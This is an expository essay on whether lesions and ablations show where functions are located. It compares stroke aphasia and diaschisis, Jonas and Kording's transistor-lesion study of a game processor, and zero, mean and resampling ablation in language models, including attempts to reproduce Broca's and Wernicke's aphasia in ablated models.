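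The residual stream is a sum, so an edit can make one term outweigh another that hasn't changed. A new weight in layer 5 might push the model towards "Paris" strongly enough to override "Seattle", even if the layer 15 weights that produced "Seattle" are intact. An edit shows where someone can change the answer, and tracing shows where restoring a state can recover it, but the model may store the fact in neither place.

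In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) defend localization but use a different method to find the components to edit. They distinguish components that retrieve a fact from those that look important because they affect the output. Editing only the retrieval components produced changes that held up better when the question was asked in another format, and made it harder to retrain the model to give the old answer. This suggests that the failure Hase and colleagues found may be partly due to causal tracing, and that researchers should judge an edit by more than whether the answer changes.

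Wang and Veitch (2025) examined the inference from the opposite direction in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by searching for the best possible edit at each chosen set of locations. Edits at random locations could change a model's behaviour as effectively as adjusting the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that its location is responsible for the behaviour, unless equally well-designed edits elsewhere fail.

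Mondal and colleagues compared training a model's Urdu neurons with training random ones, but they used only English examples. Repeating the experiment with Urdu text would show whether the neurons whose removal most harms the model's Urdu are also the best ones to train to improve it.

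## What removal does to the parts that remain

The localization claim also needs its fifth premise, locality, which is the assumption that the rest of the system works as it did before the damage. Otherwise the deficit doesn't show what the missing part contributed. In 1961 the British psychologist Richard Gregory objected to this reasoning using the example of a radio. Removing a resistor may make the radio howl, but it doesn't follow that the resistor's function was to suppress howls. The howl comes from the different circuit that the remaining parts now form. Gregory thought neurophysiologists had made this mistake when they proposed "suppressor regions" in the brain.

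Many neuropsychologists assumed anyway that damage only subtracts, since it is hard to learn about healthy minds from patients without that assumption. Alfonso Caramazza stated it openly in the 1980s, when he wrote that a patient's performance reflects a normal mental system minus whatever the damage removed. The radio violates this assumption because removing a part made it howl, which it did not do before.

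Martha Farah challenged the premise in 1994, using networks whose units excite or inhibit one another in both directions. In one of her examples, people with damage to one parietal lobe are slow to notice a target on the opposite side of space, especially when a cue has just drawn their attention to the unaffected side. Psychologists had inferred that the parietal lobe contains a mechanism for disengaging attention. Farah pointed to a network that has no such mechanism, only two competing halves, one for each side of space. Damaging one half produced the same delay, because the intact half then faced too little competition.

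Two languages that suppress each other could mislead researchers in the same way. If damage weakens one language, the other may start to intrude, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the damaged part is specialized for keeping languages apart.

### Living tissue that stops working

The best-known failure of locality in the brain is diaschisis, a loss of function in undamaged regions connected to a lesion. Constantin von Monakow described it in 1914, according to *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke*. The review *The nonlinear trajectory of post-stroke aphasia recovery* describes it as central to the language problems of the first days after a stroke.

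*What Is the Nature of Poststroke Language Recovery and Reorganization?* summarizes a study in which Saur and colleagues repeatedly scanned the brains of 14 people with aphasia after a stroke and tested their language. In the first few days, the left hemisphere's language areas responded very weakly. About 12 days after the stroke, the whole language network had become more active, along with the matching regions on the right. Within a year, the pattern had largely returned to normal and the patients' language had improved.

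Dead tissue doesn't recover, so some of the early language loss must have come from living tissue that had temporarily stopped working. A neurologist who tested these patients in the first week and attributed every deficit to the dead tissue would have overestimated what that tissue used to do. Diaschisis, which affects tissue remote from the lesion, may not explain all of the temporary loss. Tissue at the lesion's edge can also survive for a few days on a reduced blood supply and start working again if the flow returns.

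A single scan is weaker evidence than a series of scans. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a review of imaging studies, points out that most of those studies did not exclude destroyed tissue from the analysis, so reduced activity in the left hemisphere partly reflects the damage itself. Reduced activity in the right hemisphere is more informative, because the strokes that cause aphasia are usually on the left. *Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex* reports such a reduction at the back of the right temporal lobe. Diaschisis could explain it, but so could the task, because people who understand less of what they hear may also show less brain activity in response.

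Diaschisis might explain a whole type of aphasia. Damage to the thalamus, deep in the brain, can impair language, often only briefly. One hypothesis in *Thalamic Aphasia* is that the damage temporarily lowers blood flow or metabolism in the cortex, and that the aphasia ends when they recover. If so, thalamic damage impaired these patients' language even though their language was not located in the thalamus.

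Temporary methods have the same problem. The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* describes experiments on rats and songbirds in which briefly silencing or stimulating one part of the brain appeared to disturb behaviour through effects elsewhere. Surgeons do something similar when they map language with an electric current. If the current stops a patient from speaking French, the stimulated site may be labelled as a French site partly because of the current's effect on distant tissue.

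Researchers can't simply correct for diaschisis, because estimates of how common it is vary widely with the patients, the timing of the scan and the definition, but they can look for it in each patient. *Defining Hypoperfusion in Chronic Aphasia* measures blood flow in regions that look intact, which is the kind of check the locality premise needs.

### Three games on one chip

Researchers can damage each part of a computer chip in turn and compare what they infer with what engineers already know. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, still drew its first picture.

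| Games that no longer started | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Donkey Kong is a program stored in a separate memory, not in the chip, and the processor reads it one instruction at a time. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and any program may use that circuit. A neurologist with these results might still call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because removing one of them does real harm to that game and none to the other two.

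A general-purpose part can matter to only one game. Suppose a faulty transistor makes an adding circuit carry a 1 in one column whether or not it should. A game that always needs a 1 there while starting up will run normally, but a game that sometimes needs a 0 may crash. Whether a game fails depends on the numbers it adds. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would carry over to other games. Testing a fourth game could easily show that two games need a "Donkey Kong transistor".

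They think they would have learned more from the experiment if the processor had performed the same known operation at every step. A failure would then have told them something about that operation, whereas starting a game involves many different operations.

In the same experiment, Jonas and Kording "removed" each transistor by forcing it permanently on, so the circuits around it received a constant signal instead of none. Forcing the same transistors off might have changed the list of 186.

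### What to put in place of an output

An experimenter who ablates part of a language model also has to choose a value to replace its output, because the later layers will still receive some number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model, though it seems the natural value. A component may produce roughly the same large output on nearly every input, and the later layers will have adjusted to it during training. Replacing that output with zero gives them a state that never occurred in training.

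*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, makes this precise by splitting a component's output on input $x$ into its average $\mu$ and the variation around that average:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Setting a component's output to zero removes both its average and $\delta(x)$, the part that depends on the input. Setting the output to its average removes only $\delta(x)$. A third method, resampling, substitutes the component's output on another input.

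Suppose a model is translating into French and has to choose between *le* and *la*. One component outputs 9 if the noun is masculine and 11 if it is feminine, and the two are equally common. A later layer subtracts 10 and uses the result as the score for *la* over *le*, so the probability of *la* is

$$p(\textit{la}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-10)}}$$

| Replacement for the component's output | Value the later layer receives | Correct choices | Perplexity |
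|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 9 or 11 | 100% | 1.37 |
| Zero | 0 | 50% | 148 |
| Average | 10 | 50%, by guessing | 2.00 |
| Output for a random noun | 9 or 11, at random | 50% | 2.26 |
| Output for a noun of the other gender | 11 or 9 | 0% | 3.72 |

Guessing between two words gives a perplexity of 2, so losing the gender information accounts for the rise from 1.37 to 2. The further rise to 148 comes from the later layer's response to the missing 10, not from the lost gender information. Without the 10, that layer predicts *le* with near certainty for every noun. As with the howl of Gregory's radio, the remaining parts produce the error. Something similar may have happened when Cui and colleagues' core ablation left a model confidently predicting the wrong words.

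Comparing the methods therefore shows what the later layers were using. If replacing the component's output with zero does great harm and replacing it with the average does little, the later layers depended on the constant part of the output and not on how it varied with the input. If the two do similar harm, either the variation mattered or the average was close to zero. The method in the last row of the table, which substitutes the output for a noun of the other gender, gives the later layers wrong information instead of removing information. The result proves that the later layers follow this component, but it overstates what the model would lose without it.

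In practice, the choice of value matters only in some cases. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads that mattered most for mathematical word problems in Llama-3.1-8B. The score fell by 40.6 points when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3 when averages did. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) compared the two methods across many grammatical constructions. In five of seven models, the performance drops from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999), but in GPT-2 the correlation was only 0.541. Average activations were very close to zero in the five models and often far from it in GPT-2, as we would expect from the example.

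*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of ablating neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. Replacing the values of neurons selected for language tasks with misleading ones, taken from an input with a different answer, lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points. Replacing them with averages lowered it by only 6.2 points. Accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than one point with either method. The damage was selective with both methods, but an experimenter could have reported it as large or modest depending on which one they used.

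No replacement value is neutral for a component that helps signal the language, and an average depends on which texts the experimenter uses. Averaging a neuron's activity over French text preserves any constant signal that the text is French, while averaging over other languages replaces that signal with evidence that the text is in some other language. The September 2026 experiments on language-specific neurons used averages from other languages, so part of the damage they found may come from giving the model a false signal about the language of the text. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies languages with little training text, used averages from the language the model was transferring from, and found that zeros were harsher and gave more variable results.

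### Imitating aphasia in a language model

If grammar and meaning had separate locations in a language model, ablating one or the other might reproduce the contrast between the ungrammatical speech of Broca's aphasia and the fluent but empty speech of Wernicke's. Several groups tried this in 2026.

Roll and colleagues collected 112,426 outputs from their five ablated models and used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check them for 21 symptoms of aphasia. Damage to feed-forward blocks tended to make the text vague, formulaic or off-topic, while damage to attention did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. The difference was reliable but small. A program that used the symptoms to predict which of the two had been damaged in a model it had not seen before was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

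The models' symptoms also looked different from those of patients. Word-finding trouble appeared in 22.2% of the human samples and 0.3% of the models' outputs, while getting stuck in repetition appeared in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the outputs. Much of what the models did wrong wasn't caused by the ablation. In longer answers, the average rate of repetition, stock phrases and straying off topic was 33.4% after ablation and 32.3% in the intact models. The average after ablation includes many mild ablations, which dilute the effect, but the intact model should still be scored with the same test.

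Roll and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on setting weights to zero. They replaced the weights with the average of their matrix instead and got similar results. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average was so close to zero that the replacements had only about 0.2% of the magnitude of the original weights. Replacing a component's output with its usual output would have been a better test.

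The seven-billion-weight model had shown no symptoms after single-layer ablation, but the contrast between the two kinds of damage returned when the researchers ablated several layers together. Zeroing a quarter of one type of feed-forward matrix made 41% of the answers loop, compared with 2% for one type of attention matrix.

Other studies are more favourable to the comparison with patients. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, trained copies of two models on transcripts of people with Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia and ranked components by how much they contributed to the training. They then damaged up to 2% of the components, starting with the highest-ranked, and gave the models a text version of a standard clinical test. Targeted damage lowered the score more than random damage of the same size.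 The Broca and Wernicke ablations left an ordinary model with similarly low scores, but the Wernicke ablation did more harm in a mixture-of-experts model.

Wang and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that the mixture-of-experts model separates the two kinds of aphasia better. But the score measures the severity of an aphasia, not its type, so the gap shows only that one ablation was more damaging. Their sample answers are more suggestive. Asked "How are you today?", the mixture-of-experts model answered only "Yes" after the Broca ablation, but one prompt is weak evidence. Their choice of components is also questionable, because the components that matter most for learning to imitate a patient may not be the ones whose loss would make a model speak like one.

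The July 2026 study by Yang and colleagues matched nearly every patient's picture-naming errors by adding noise to a model, but it picked the best of 200,000 runs for each patient. When the researchers drew only five settings at random, 34.9% of patients had a good match. When they instead drew five invented profiles, in which the frequency of each error type was realistic but independent of the others, 25.8% did. The damaged model's combinations of errors were therefore somewhat more like those of patients than chance would produce, but most of the good matches came from searching so many runs.

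A patient and a model might both name 60% of pictures correctly but fail on entirely different ones. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the same model with 88 patients picture by picture. They again used noise, which they preferred to zeroing because its strength can be varied and it disturbs the model's activations less. For six of eight response types, including correct answers and errors of meaning, the pictures that were hard for patients tended to be hard for the model too (correlations of 0.32 to 0.50). For the other two response types, words that only sound like the target and invented words unrelated to it, the correlations were about 0.1 and not significant.

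The researchers had predicted this split because the model builds words from fragments of text and has no stage that assembles sounds. They already had some evidence for it, since the July study had found that the model rarely produced similar-sounding words. Still, predicting differences from what the model lacks is a better basis for comparison than looking for resemblances. The correlations for the other six types might partly reflect something simpler, such as rare words being hard for both people and models.

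### A skill found on one task

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) is the most direct attempt to produce a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers first trained a classifier to sort text into healthy speech, three groups of aphasia and "model scrambles", which are breakdowns such as endless loops and stray brackets. Without this last class, the classifier would have to label some of these breakdowns as aphasia. Human experts had judged the outputs of earlier methods to be scrambles.

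The search then worked on one answer at a time, either the story of Cinderella or an explanation of how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. It ranked the model's attention heads by how aphasic the answer became without each one, zeroed more and more of them until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%, and restored any that proved unnecessary. Across seven models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia), it succeeded in 38 of 42 settings. The other four ended in scrambled text. With 101 heads zeroed, Llama-2-13B began its story "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

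Restoring a single head ended the aphasia-like answer for a median of 83% of the heads in a set, but 80% of the new answers were scrambles and only 13% resembled healthy speech. If each head had supplied its own share of the model's grammar, restoring one should have improved the answer a little. A head's effect evidently depended on which others were missing, and the locality premise rules this out. The sets for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia also overlapped heavily, sharing a median of 54% of the smaller set's heads.

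The success didn't carry over to other tasks. When the researchers gave the ablated models new prompts, including the other original task, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. The ablations still lowered the median number of correct answers on 15 short questions from 8.5 to 4. So the damage to language was general, but the "Broca" or "Wernicke" pattern was specific to the one answer in which the search had found it.

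This result is not surprising after such a search, because Llama-2-13B has 1,600 attention heads, and a few of the vast number of ways to remove some of them will give a single answer almost any form. When the researchers instead left the heads intact and added the average difference between patients' and healthy people's transcripts to the model's activations, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for the ablations of the same models. A style of speech can therefore transfer between tasks in these models, but the ablations failed to capture it. The added pattern doesn't locate a skill either, since it shows how to push a model towards aphasic speech but not which parts normally prevent it.

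Many tasks require the same skill, such as grammar. Telling the story of Cinderella takes grammar, but it also takes following the instruction, knowing the plot and producing particular words. If a model without certain heads tells the story ungrammatically but explains how to make a sandwich in grammatical sentences, it can still use grammar without those heads, and they mattered only to one answer, much as 186 transistors mattered to one game.

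An experimenter who wants to locate a skill should therefore choose components using one task, then test the same components on other tasks that share the skill and as little else as possible. For French, they could choose neurons using encyclopedia articles and test them on dialogue, grammaticality judgements and questions about a story. The September 2026 experiments pass a modest version of this test, because neurons chosen by their activity on ordinary text also mattered for reading comprehension in the target language.
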